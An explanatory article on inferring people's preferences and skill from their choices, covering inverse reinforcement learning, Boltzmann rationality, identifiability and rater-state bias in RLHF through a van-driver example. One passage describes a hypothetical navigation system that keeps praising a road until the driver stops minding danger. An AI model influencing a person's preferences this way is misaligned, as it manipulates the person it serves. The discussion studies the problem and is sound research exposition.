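# Do people's preferences and skill stay fixed during a task, and how should estimates of them allow for change?

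## What is assumed when a person is treated as fixed during a task?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. Economists apply it to purchases and survey answers, psychologists to laboratory choices, and engineers to driving records, demonstrations given to robots and people's ratings of chatbot answers. One choice reveals very little, so analysts collect many over an episode, a continuous stretch of behaviour such as a driver's working day or an afternoon of labelling. To combine these choices, they nearly always assume that the person's preferences and skill stay the same throughout the episode.

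### Inferring a reward from a choice of road

For example, a driver might make twenty one-way van trips between a warehouse and a shop in a long working day, choosing between two roads each time. The safe road (A) takes 30 minutes and has one dangerous junction. The fast road (B) takes 20 minutes and has three dangerous junctions.

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act for reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the van is and how heavy the traffic is. An action is something the driver can do in a state, such as turning left. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. States, actions, rewards and dynamics together make up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that gives the probability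 of each action in each state.

The reward parameters, θ, represent how much this driver cares about time and danger. If each minute lowers the reward by 0.1 and each dangerous junction lowers it by 1, the safe road has a reward of r_A = −(30 × 0.1) − 1 = −4, and the fast road has a reward of r_B = −(20 × 0.1) − 3 = −5.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ramachandran and Amir define it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead tries to infer the reward function from the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied IRL to driving. They trained a model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers, then used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination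 of a partly completed trip.

A driver who prefers the safe road will still take the other one now and then, so the analyst needs a rule that connects rewards to imperfect choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of an option c proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over all the options c′.

With two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry or logit model,

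P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably choices follow the person's own rewards. With β = 1, the driver takes the safe road with probability σ(−4 + 5) = σ(1), or about 0.73. The probability rises to 0.95 with β = 3 and falls to 0.5 with β = 0. When a person makes a series of decisions, such as one at each junction, the same formula applies with r replaced by the value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards expected to follow.

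Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann model. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. The Boltzmann model is then the distribution with maximum entropy, roughly the one that assumes the least beyond that fact, and a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The paper also applies the formula to both comparisons and demonstrations. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. The assumption described next therefore applies to both kinds of data.

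### One θ and one β for the whole episode

To estimate θ and β from the driver's day, the analyst writes down the probability of each of the twenty choices and multiplies them:

L(θ, β) = P(c₁ | θ, β) × P(c₂ | θ, β) × … × P(c₂₀ | θ, β).

The choices have a time subscript, but θ and β do not, because they are assumed to stay fixed during the task. This assumption is called stationarity. The likelihood is a product over the choices, so multiplying the same terms in a different order does not change it. Suppose one driver takes the safe road ten times in the morning and the fast road ten times in the afternoon, while another driver alternates between them. If conditions on the two roads stay the same all day, both drivers yield exactly the same likelihood. For both, the best fit puts the probability of the safe road at one half, although the first driver was never undecided.

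Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe the assumption as one that the person's policy does not change over time. They find it in the vast majority of work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), including work that drops other assumptions about human rationality. Behaviour can still vary under a fixed policy. A driver may take one road in fog and another in sunshine, provided that the state includes fog and the driver would respond to it in the same way at nine o'clock and at five.

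The same product appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Labellers say which of two outputs they prefer, and the developer picks the reward parameters that maximise a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities over all the comparisons, using the same parameters for each one. The developer usually sets β to 1, since comparisons alone do not determine it. One variant assumes that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model in 90 per cent of cases and answers at random in the rest, but this error rate is also constant throughout the task. But the survey also notes that the order of questions matters, because labellers become familiar with the task, their preferences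 may evolve as they answer, and their effort varies with fatigue or boredom.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person observes θ, the parameters of that reward. A single random draw sets θ and the starting state before the first move. The state can then change at every step, but θ stays fixed, and the formal definition calls it a "static" parameter. The person's behaviour can still change during the game. For example, if a navigation system sometimes picks the road itself, a driver who knows it is watching may accept a worse road early on to show it what they prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is in general not the best policy. They assume that the preferences the driver is trying to convey stay constant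 and that the driver knows them from the start.

### Four things that can change

Suppose the analyst notices that the driver took the safe road about 73 per cent of the time before midday and about 27 per cent of the time afterwards. With β = 1, any of the following would produce the afternoon figure exactly.

The driver may have stopped minding dangerous junctions, so that the penalty for each one falls from 1 to 0. That is a change in θ, what the person values. Or the driver may have come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that new traffic lights have made two of the three junctions on the fast road safe. The penalties per minute and per junction stay the same, but the driver now rates the fast road at −3 instead of −5. Or roadworks may have added 20 minutes to the safe road, which changes the situation but not the driver's values or beliefs about junctions.

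The remaining candidate is a change in reliability, β. Fatigue might lower β and bring a driver's choices closer to chance, but in this model the probability of choosing the preferred road never falls below one half if β is zero or greater. A clear reversal in the choices is therefore evidence against fatigue as the only explanation. A drift from 73 per cent to 60 per cent is not, and in that case a change in θ is hard to distinguish from a change in β.

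Standard IRL allows for only one of these, the changed situation, and only if the analyst recorded it. It mostly leaves out beliefs because the analyst takes the dynamics as known and assumes that the person knows them too. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), a method developed for foraging animals, relaxes this assumption by estimating the agent's internal model of the task along with its rewards. Skill, in the ordinary sense of how well a person's actions serve their own goals, combines beliefs about how the task works, the reliability β and the ability to plan ahead.

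It is not always clear whether a person's preferences have changed or only their beliefs. Giles and Chan give three examples: a person who gets quicker at demonstrating a task to a robot as they understand its dynamics, a labeller who grasps the instructions only after some examples, and a listener who cannot know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. The demonstrator and the labeller change because their beliefs about the task develop. For the listener, it is unclear whether the first album changed their taste or revealed one they already had. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats inferring the preferences of people who are still learning while observed as a separate problem.

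β is also less purely a fact about the person than its name suggests. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a probabilistic model for driving records, which are noisy. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) recovers that model as a special case from a quite different premise: drivers always take the best road, and their choices look random because the observer does not see everything that matters to them. On this reading, if some unrecorded influence starts to vary in the afternoon, the estimated β will fall even though the driver is choosing as carefully as before. The remedy in that paper is an extended state with room for the unobserved features.

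### Thirst as part of the state

Some apparent changes of preference also disappear when the analyst describes the state more fully. Suppose the fast road passes a kiosk that sells water, and the driver goes that way when thirsty but loses interest after a drink. An analyst who records only roads and times, and not thirst, will infer that the kiosk's value to the driver rises and falls several times a day.

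Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a theory that handles this with one unchanging reward function. The state has an external part (the road) and an internal part: a list of bodily quantities h_i, such as hydration, each with an ideal level h_i*. Drive measures the distance from the ideal,

d = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|^m)^(1/n),

and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive. Take m = 4 and n = 2, with thirst as the only need, so that drive is the square of the shortfall. A drink that supplies one unit of water is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a driver who is five units short and 1 to a driver who is one unit short. To a driver who needs nothing it is worth −1, since it overshoots. Added to the road rewards above, these figures send the very thirsty driver past the kiosk almost every time (−5 + 9 = 4, against −4 for the safe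 road). The slightly thirsty driver has no preference between the roads, and the driver who has just drunk can pass the kiosk without stopping, so returns to the safe road 73 per cent of the time. No parameter has moved.

The description has to be full enough. Under the same formula, a driver who is five units short of both food and water gets only about 5.7 from the drink, because hunger reduces the value of relieving thirst. To an analyst who tracked thirst but not hunger, the driver's preferences would still seem to change.

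This rewriting is useful when the added variable can be measured or predicted without using the choices it explains. The analyst can ask when the driver last drank, and thirst grows in a roughly predictable way, so the model gives a forecast for the next crossing that could turn out wrong. If the analyst instead adds a variable called "mood" and infers its value from whichever road the driver took, mood is a varying θ under another name, and the model has as many unknowns as before and gives no forecast.

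This kind of renaming is always possible. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that a single static reward function can reproduce any chosen scoring of entire histories of situations, attitudes and actions, provided that the state contains the history so far. The proof does not show which scoring to choose. If a navigation system keeps praising the fast road until the driver no longer minds dangerous junctions, the extra risk is a loss by the driver's earlier attitude, while the saved time is a gain by the later one. Including the driver's current attitude in the state does not settle which attitude to use for scoring. Carroll and colleagues think that satiation and changes of belief should generally not count as changes of reward, but they add that present reward-learning methods do not separate these from preferences,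 so an estimate made before breakfast may well differ from one made after it.

### Why analysts assume it anyway

With β set to 1, the fixed driver has two parameters, a cost per minute and a cost per junction. If both can take any value on each crossing, there are forty parameters to estimate from twenty binary choices. A model that lets θ vary therefore needs another restriction to replace the assumption that θ is fixed. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, allows rewards to change over time but favours explanations with as few switches as possible, or with features that stay the same throughout.

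Holding θ constant also lets evidence accumulate across choices. An analyst might compare two hypotheses, that the driver is careful and takes the safe road with probability 0.73, or that the driver is hurried and takes it with probability 0.27. Each safe choice multiplies the odds in favour of the careful driver by about 2.7, and each fast choice divides them by the same amount. If the odds start even, fourteen safe choices and six fast ones raise them to nearly 3,000 to 1. If θ were drawn afresh before each crossing, the nineteen earlier choices would give no evidence about what the driver wants now, and the odds would never exceed 2.7 to 1.

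Assuming that the person is fixed makes assistance games easier to solve. Because the human's only private information is a parameter θ observed once at the start, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the two-player game to a single-agent planning problem, which takes exponentially less computation than the general case. They also show that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the machine's current belief about θ, so the machine can discard the rest of the history.

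Over a short episode, the assumption that a person stays fixed is often close enough. Researchers can make it more accurate by letting people practise before data collection begins. Giles and Chan found some support for this approach in simulation. When they analysed a learning demonstrator as if it were fixed, inference was worst on the earliest demonstrations and improved as the demonstrator's behaviour stabilised.

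Whether an episode is short enough to treat a person as fixed depends partly on how much data it yields. Suppose the driver's preference for the safe road strengthens slightly during the day, so that β(r_A − r_B) rises from 1 to 1.2 and the probability of choosing the safe road rises from 0.73 to 0.77. With twenty crossings, the sampling error on that probability is about 0.10, which is larger than the change, so treating the driver as fixed does little harm. With 2,000 comparisons from a labeller whose preferences moved by the same amount, the sampling error is only about 0.01, and ignoring the change introduces an error that matters.

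## Can a change of goal be told apart from a change of skill?

A pooled estimate treats every choice in an episode as coming from one θ and one β. If either changes during the episode, the calculation still returns a definite number. How misleading that number is depends on what changed and on which questions the analyst asked before and after the change.

### What a pooled estimate returns

Suppose the analyst asks the van driver to choose between hypothetical roads instead of watching real trips. The driver's rewards stay at −0.1 per minute and −1 per dangerous junction all day, as before, but tiredness lowers β from 2 in the morning to 0.5 in the evening. In the morning questions, both roads are equally dangerous, but one is ten minutes quicker. In the evening questions, both roads take equally long, but one has one fewer dangerous junction. The better road is worth 1 more than the other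 in both cases. The driver picks it 88 per cent of the time in the morning and 62 per cent in the evening.

An analyst who fixes β at 1 will infer from those rates a gap of 2 for the ten minutes and 0.5 for the junction. Each minute then seems to lower a road's score by 0.2 and each dangerous junction by 0.5, so the driver would appear willing to drive only 2.5 extra minutes to avoid a dangerous junction, when the true figure is ten. The safe road from the warehouse then scores −(30 × 0.2) − 0.5 = −6.5, and the fast road scores −(20 × 0.2) − 1.5 = −5.5. A navigation system that used these scores would send the driver down the road the driver likes less, only because the questions about danger came last. Fitting a single β instead of fixing it at 1 would not help, because it would rescale both gaps by the same factor and the estimate would still be 2.5 minutes.

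Shuffling the questions removes most of this error, because half the answers to each question now come at β = 2 and half at β = 0.5. On the ten-minute question, the driver picks the better road 75 per cent of the time overall, so the analyst infers a gap of 1.11. On a question about two dangerous junctions, with a true gap of 2, the driver picks the better road 98 per cent of the time at β = 2 and 73 per cent at β = 0.5. The average is 86 per cent, which implies a gap of 1.79. The estimated ratio between the two gaps is therefore 1.61 instead of 2, and the analyst values avoiding a junction at about eight minutes instead of ten.

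The estimates put the gaps in the right order, because a bigger gap raises the choice rate at any positive β. But they distort the sizes, because an alert driver already picks the preferred option almost 100 per cent of the time when the gap is big, and almost all the errors there come from the tired half of the day. A true gap of 4 is estimated as only 2.76. No single value of β can correct this distortion, because the three estimates correspond to β = 1.11, 0.89 and 0.69.

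A change of goal, by contrast, can produce an estimate of a preference the driver never had. Suppose the driver starts the day enjoying the road past the harbour, with a weight of +1 compared with an otherwise identical road, and is sick of it by midday, with a weight of −1. If β is 1 throughout and the questions are spread evenly over the day, the pooled weight is 0. More data would make the analyst more confident in this estimate. After 2,000 answers the standard error is about 0.045, so the analyst would confidently rule out both of the true values. If the change had come after 70 per cent of the answers, the estimate would be 0.37, which mostly reflects when the change happened. An analyst who also lets β vary will find that β = 0, which means the driver chooses at random, fits just as well, so a complete change of goal can be mistaken for a complete lack of skill.

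### Only the product of β and θ shows in choices

Estimating the parameters separately for each part of the day helps, but β and θ still can't be identified separately. A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value. The Boltzmann model multiplies every weight in θ by β, so doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Even a million choices made at the same moment would therefore determine only the product β_t θ_t.

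Suppose the products β_t θ_t for speed and safety are (2, 1) in the morning and (1, 0.5) in the evening. Either β has halved, or the driver now cares half as much about both. The choices fit both explanations equally well. If the evening products are (1, 2) instead, a change in β alone cannot explain the difference, because multiplying (2, 1) by a positive number never gives (1, 2). The direction of the vector β_t θ_t gives the driver's trade-offs, and its length combines how reliably the driver chooses with how strongly the driver cares.

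Only the direction of (1, 0.5) matters for choosing the driver's route, so its two readings rank every pair of roads identically. The difference between them matters when someone has to weigh the driver's wishes against another person's, because the driver either still minds danger as much as at breakfast but has become careless about showing it, or now minds danger less.

The same ambiguity affects demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that under a softmax rule (another name for the Boltzmann formula), raising the assumed reward of a subgoal also raises the demonstrator's assumed ability to reach it, so the analyst has to readjust β to compensate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if β, the dynamics and the rate at which the person discounts the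 future are all known, behaviour determines the reward except for certain ways of moving reward between states and outcomes that don't change how actions compare. The theorem doesn't provide a way to determine β.

An analyst can estimate β by assuming that one preference stays fixed. For example, if the questions also involve tolls, and the driver plausibly values money the same all day, then a fall in the money weight along with all the others suggests that β fell. Choice-survey researchers, who call β "scale", face the same confound when they ask whether tastes shift between early and late questions.

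However, the direction can also change because a person stops paying attention to a feature they still care about. A tired driver may stop reading the line about junctions and decide on time alone, which changes the products from (2, 1) to (2, 0). The test above would count this as a change of taste, but the driver may care about junctions as much as before and would say so if reminded. A single β cannot represent this lapse in attention, because it applies to all features equally. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality value. In its setting, a person first demonstrates a task without guidance, then gives more demonstrations after the robot has directed their attention to features that the first ones left unclear. The model uses a separate set of rationality values for each phase and the same reward for both.

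This works because the researchers changed the person's attention themselves and know when they did it. Without that knowledge, the product problem returns for each feature, because if reliability can vary freely by feature, the analyst can describe any weakening of a taste as a lapse of attention.

### A reward that is free to change fits anything

Dropping every restriction on θ_t leaves the analyst with nothing to estimate. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* builds on a result from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that makes this exact. Take any behaviour that gives every action some positive probability, and let it vary over time in any way at all. Write π_t(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s at time t. Then choose any function ν_t(s) for the value of being in state s at that time, set to zero at the end of the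 episode. The reward

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

makes precisely that behaviour optimal for a maximum-entropy agent, one that values unpredictability as well as reward and so follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Here γ is the discount on the future and s′ is the next state.

The driver's choice has no later consequences, so ν can be zero. A driver who takes the safe road 73 per cent of the time then gets a reward of log 0.73 = −0.31 for that road and log 0.27 = −1.31 for the fast road. If the percentages swap after midday, so do the rewards. These rewards fit the day's choices perfectly but don't predict tomorrow's. Because ν can be chosen freely, infinitely many other rewards fit equally well. On a grid of 25 cells over 50 time steps, ν alone has 1,250 values that behaviour doesn't determine.

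Observing a second agent can help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that, in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, the behaviour of two suitably different agents with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant. Treating the morning driver and the evening driver as those two agents would assume that their reward is the same, but the analyst is trying to find out whether it is.

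### Questions with known values

The most direct way to separate β from θ is to ask some questions for which the analyst already knows the rewards. The analyst could tell the driver that, for the next few questions, only time matters and each minute lowers the reward by 0.1. The analyst could then offer two roads whose travel times differ by ten minutes, so the reward gap is 1. If the driver chooses the faster road 88 per cent of the time in the morning and 62 per cent in the evening, β is 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening. Dividing the earlier readings of 2 and 0.5 by these values recovers the true gap of 1 for both the ten minutes and the junction.

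Telling a change of goal from a change of skill takes a fair number of calibration questions. With thirty in each half of the day, the difference between 88 and 62 per cent is about 2.4 standard errors.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this kind of calibration for a constant β. In simulated grid worlds, they fitted β to five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person chose badly, inference was much better with the fitted β than with the usual default of 1, and about as good as with the true value.

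They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. When the assumed β is high, every choice counts as strong evidence, including mistakes. If the driver takes the worse of two roads whose rewards differ by 2, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 0.27 at β = 0.5 but only 0.02 at β = 2, so an analyst who assumes the higher value will start to reject the true reward. Someone who calibrates in the morning and uses the result all day will overestimate β in the evening, when fatigue has lowered it.

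The evidence from real people is thin. Seven users each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues used four of the functions to fit β and the fifth to test it. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, which were deliberately made hard with slippery controls, but made little difference to the comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly. In simulation, fitting β did not help when the person was systematically over-optimistic about outcomes. The researchers estimated one β for each type of feedback, so detecting drift would require calibration items spread throughout the session.

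Another difficulty, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, is that it may be hard to get a person to adopt somebody else's reward. A driver who is told to care only about time may try harder than usual, or may still be cautious at dangerous junctions. Either would make β on the calibration items a poor guide to β on the real questions. The items should at least have the same format as the real questions, because reliability differed so much between comparisons and demonstrations.

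Many analysts do not estimate β, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for IRL require the designer to specify it. The paper tests its method on simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, assuming each of the four values in turn for each demonstrator. It leaves estimating even a constant β from the demonstrations to future work.

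### Repeated and shuffled questions

An easier design is to repeat some questions without telling the driver, several times in the morning and several times in the evening. The analyst needs to know only how often two answers to the same question agree, not which answer is right. If the driver answers afresh each time, the expected rates of agreement for a question with a true gap of 1 and β = 2 in the morning are as follows.

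| What happens by evening | Two morning answers | Two evening answers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| β falls to 0.5 | 79% | 53% | 59% |
| The preference shrinks to a quarter | 79% | 53% | 59% |
| The preference reverses | 79% | 79% | 21% |

A reversal is easy to detect because the driver is as consistent as ever within each half of the day but contradicts the morning's answers in the evening. The pooled estimate could not distinguish this from random choice. The second and third rows are identical, however, because agreement also depends only on the product of β and the gap. To tell those two cases apart, the analyst has to repeat questions about several features. If consistency falls on questions about time, danger and tolls by amounts that one common factor can explain, lower β is the simplest explanation. If it falls only on the danger questions,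 the driver's taste or attention has changed. Known-value items can then help resolve any remaining ambiguity.

When a question is repeated, a driver who remembers the earlier answer may simply give it again, which makes β look higher and preferences look more stable than they are. Spacing the repeats widely and changing incidental details, such as road names, reduces this effect.

Asking the questions in random order keeps the analyst from attributing an effect of the time of day to the subject of the question. This happened in the first example, where danger appeared unimportant because the driver was tired when the subject came up. Random order also gives each half of the day the same mixture of questions, so the analyst can split the data by time and compare the halves directly. It cannot separate β from θ, and if the analyst never splits the data, the compression in the second example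 remains.

### Few switches or shared features

When the analyst cannot choose the questions, as with driving records, the restriction has to come from the model. *Efficient Reward Identification* looks for an explanation with few switches between rewards. Its algorithm starts at the end of the episode and extends an interval backwards until no single reward can explain all the behaviour inside it, then starts a new interval there. The paper proves that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches in polynomial time.

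The proof assumes that the analyst knows the dynamics and the person's exact choice probabilities in every state at every time step. In practice the analyst must estimate these probabilities from recorded trajectories, and the paper tests how many are needed. In a grid of 25 cells, with 50 time steps and five true switches, the method recovered all five at the right times from 8 million trajectories. With 1 million it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 about one, so sparse data make a changing agent look more stable than it is.

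No person could supply this much data. If one trajectory is a working day, 8 million trajectories would take 8 million working days, and the driver's goals would have to change at the same times every day. The result shows that the problem can be solved under these assumptions, but it gives little reason to expect a solution from a single session.

The paper's alternative uses a few fixed features whose weights change, and the analyst does not need to know the features beforehand. In the test, an agent's interest in a home cell and a water cell drifted over time, and the method recovered both features. The authors then placed the agent in new grids with blocked or sticky cells and measured how well each learned reward predicted behaviour there, with higher scores being better. In the blocked grid, the method scored −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a reward held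 constant over time, even though the constant-reward method had been given the correct features.

Both versions fix the agent's weight on unpredictability at 1, which amounts to fixing β, so only the reward can change. The paper's method estimates when a change happened, but if a demonstrator kept the same goals and became careless halfway through, the estimate would show a switch in reward.

### Why the assumptions cannot come from behaviour

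All of these remedies rely on something beyond the choices themselves: a reward the analyst dictated, a stable value for money, or a preference for few switches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

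Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. The driver's behaviour alone is therefore consistent with at least three absurd accounts. The driver may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. The driver may want to do exactly what they did, and do it perfectly. Or the driver may hate everything they did and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. Watching the driver in more towns does not help, because each account applies in every town.

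Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that the absurd pairs are among the simplest available, since a short program can build each of them from the policy. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair about as simple as the original. So even if simplicity led to the correct account of a person, it could not distinguish that account from the one in which all their preferences are reversed.

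This last result has a direct counterpart in the Boltzmann model, because (−β) × (−θ) equals β × θ. When the driver starts avoiding the harbour road at midday, the choices fit two explanations equally well: the driver's taste has reversed, or the driver has the same taste but has begun to act against it. Analysts rule out the second by requiring β to be zero or greater. This is an assumption that no number of choices could establish, though it is so natural that it is easy to overlook.

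The paper proves the theorem about arbitrary rewards and the result about reversal. It also claims that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, but it calls this a conjecture and supports it only with qualitative argument. Human biases are complicated, but a complicated account may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, particularly if something like goals and plans really does produce it. This objection doesn't rule out the reversed account, so some outside information is still necessary. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) likewise says that the planner and reward together contain more information than the policy does, and that someone who knew the planner could work back from the policy to the preferences.

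Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the analyst will need only some minimal assumptions about the planner, plus enough data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give this hope some support with simulations in *Human irrationality*. They simulated people with specific flaws, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism or an exaggerated sense of control, and inferred their rewards using correct and incorrect models of the flaw. Treating a systematically biased person as just noisy could give worse results than keeping the initial guess. But in many cases a model with the right kind of flaw in the wrong amount still did better than the noisy model. Even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than ignoring it.

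In the same simulations, lower skill could make preferences easier to infer. In a merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so observing the driver gave almost no information about which reward applied (a gain of 0.004, where about 1.39 would identify it with certainty). A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they valued speed, and the gain was 0.696. A tired driver who has stopped thinking ahead could therefore reveal preferences that a rested driver would not, provided that the analyst models the tiredness correctly. If the analyst assumes the driver is fully rested, the same behaviour will look like a change of goal.

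Chan and colleagues knew the true rewards and flaws because they had created them, and their artificial people did not change during the task. With real people, the analyst has to guess the kind of flaw and when it began. One cautious response is to keep several explanations open. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and time-inconsistent biases jointly, and acknowledges that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences. Its method then gives a probability for each explanation. For the evening driver, this would mean reporting how likely tiredness is and how likely a weaker dislike of danger is, instead of a single estimate that hides the uncertainty between them.

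### When shifts in raters' states cancel out

With many people instead of one, it is natural to hope that these changes will average out. Some labellers are tired while others are fresh, and a large RLHF dataset mixes them all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out when this should and should not happen. They let the score of an answer y to a prompt x depend on the rater's state s, which covers mood, attention and self-control. The probability that a rater in that state prefers y to y′ is

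p_s = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)).

The reward model is not given the rater's state, s. Its training data reflect the average of p_s over whatever states the raters were in, and developers fit one fixed reward to that average.

If the states are independent across raters and over time, and the choice probabilities they produce average to the one implied by the stable preference, they act like extra noise and their effect fades as labels accumulate. It is not enough for the reward gap to average to its stable value. If the gap is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the average choice rate is 0.69, which implies a gap of 0.80 instead of 1, and more data will not correct the error. This is the same compression as in the shuffled example above.

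Averaging over labels does not remove shifts that tend in one direction. Suppose a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a shifted state that changes the probability of preferring y by δ. The average probability is then p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the unshifted probability. If 20 per cent of labels are affected and δ is 0.15, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.53, and the fitted reward gap moves from 0 to about 0.12. This happens even if every rater works independently.

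Shared working conditions do not change the average shift in this model, but they make it harder to measure because they reduce the independent information. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Training can then enlarge a small gap. Under the standard method, developers optimise the chatbot for the learned reward, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, shifting the reward gap between two answers by Δr multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(Δr/λ). With λ = 0.1, a shift of 0.12 more than triples the odds. Developers usually check a reward model against held-out human labels, but this would not reveal the problem if those labels came from raters in the same condition.

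The formula covers changes in both goals and skill, but only a change in what raters value would favour a particular type of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict such a change. They expect raters under sustained strain to come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, and they expect this preference to strengthen as the raters are exposed to more distressing material.

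This is a hypothesis with a proposed audit, and the numbers above are illustrations. The paper's evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it claims no direct evidence that RLHF raters' states changed their preference labels. According to the paper, the hypothesis would be weakened if label patterns stayed stable over time after accounting for prompt topic, model version and changes in the instructions. The proposed pilot would run 200 prompts through three successive training stages of one open model to test whether the predicted answer style can be measured reliably. It cannot show that raters' states caused that style. For that, researchers would need each rater's labels in order, with a record of working conditions, or an experiment that deliberately varies those conditions.

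## Does skill stay constant during a task?

When a task has a right answer, the analyst knows which option the person is trying to pick, so every item works like a calibration question. A doctor reading a scan wants to spot any cancer, and a labeller shown a photo of a frog should answer "frog". Data from cancer screening show that accuracy can change during a session without a change in skill, although a change in skill is the natural explanation.

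### Practice

People improve at most tasks they repeat, quickly at first and then more slowly. Newell and Rosenbloom described this in 1981 as the power law of practice. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write it for accuracy as

p_t = p_∞ − (p_∞ − p_1) t^(−c),

where p_t is the accuracy on item t, p_1 is the accuracy at the start, p_∞ is the level that the person approaches in the long run, and c sets the speed of learning. With c = 0.5, the gap between current and final accuracy halves by the 4th item, but it takes until the 100th item to shrink to a tenth and until the 10,000th to shrink to a hundredth.

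On an exponential curve, the gap instead shrinks by the same proportion on every item. At 20 per cent per item, it falls below a tenth of its starting size after 11 items and below a hundredth after 21. If an analyst gives people 20 practice items before collecting data, an exponential learner will have almost finished improving, while the power-law learner will still have more than a fifth of the gap to close.

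Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, in *The power law repealed* (2000), found that individual people's learning curves look exponential, and that averaging them can produce a curve that looks like a power law. Suppose two drivers each lose ten minutes to wrong turns on an unfamiliar route. One halves the lost time on each further trip and the other cuts it by 10 per cent. Their average loss falls by 30 per cent on the first repeat, from 10 minutes to 7, but by only 10 per cent on the eleventh, although neither driver's rate of learning has changed. By then the quick driver loses almost no time, so the average falls at the slow driver's rate. A warm-up period can therefore work well, but it has to be long enough for the slow learners. The slow driver here needs 22 trips after the first to cut the lost time to a tenth.

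### Watching for rare events

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from long periods of monitoring. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is the reason for rules such as giving airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

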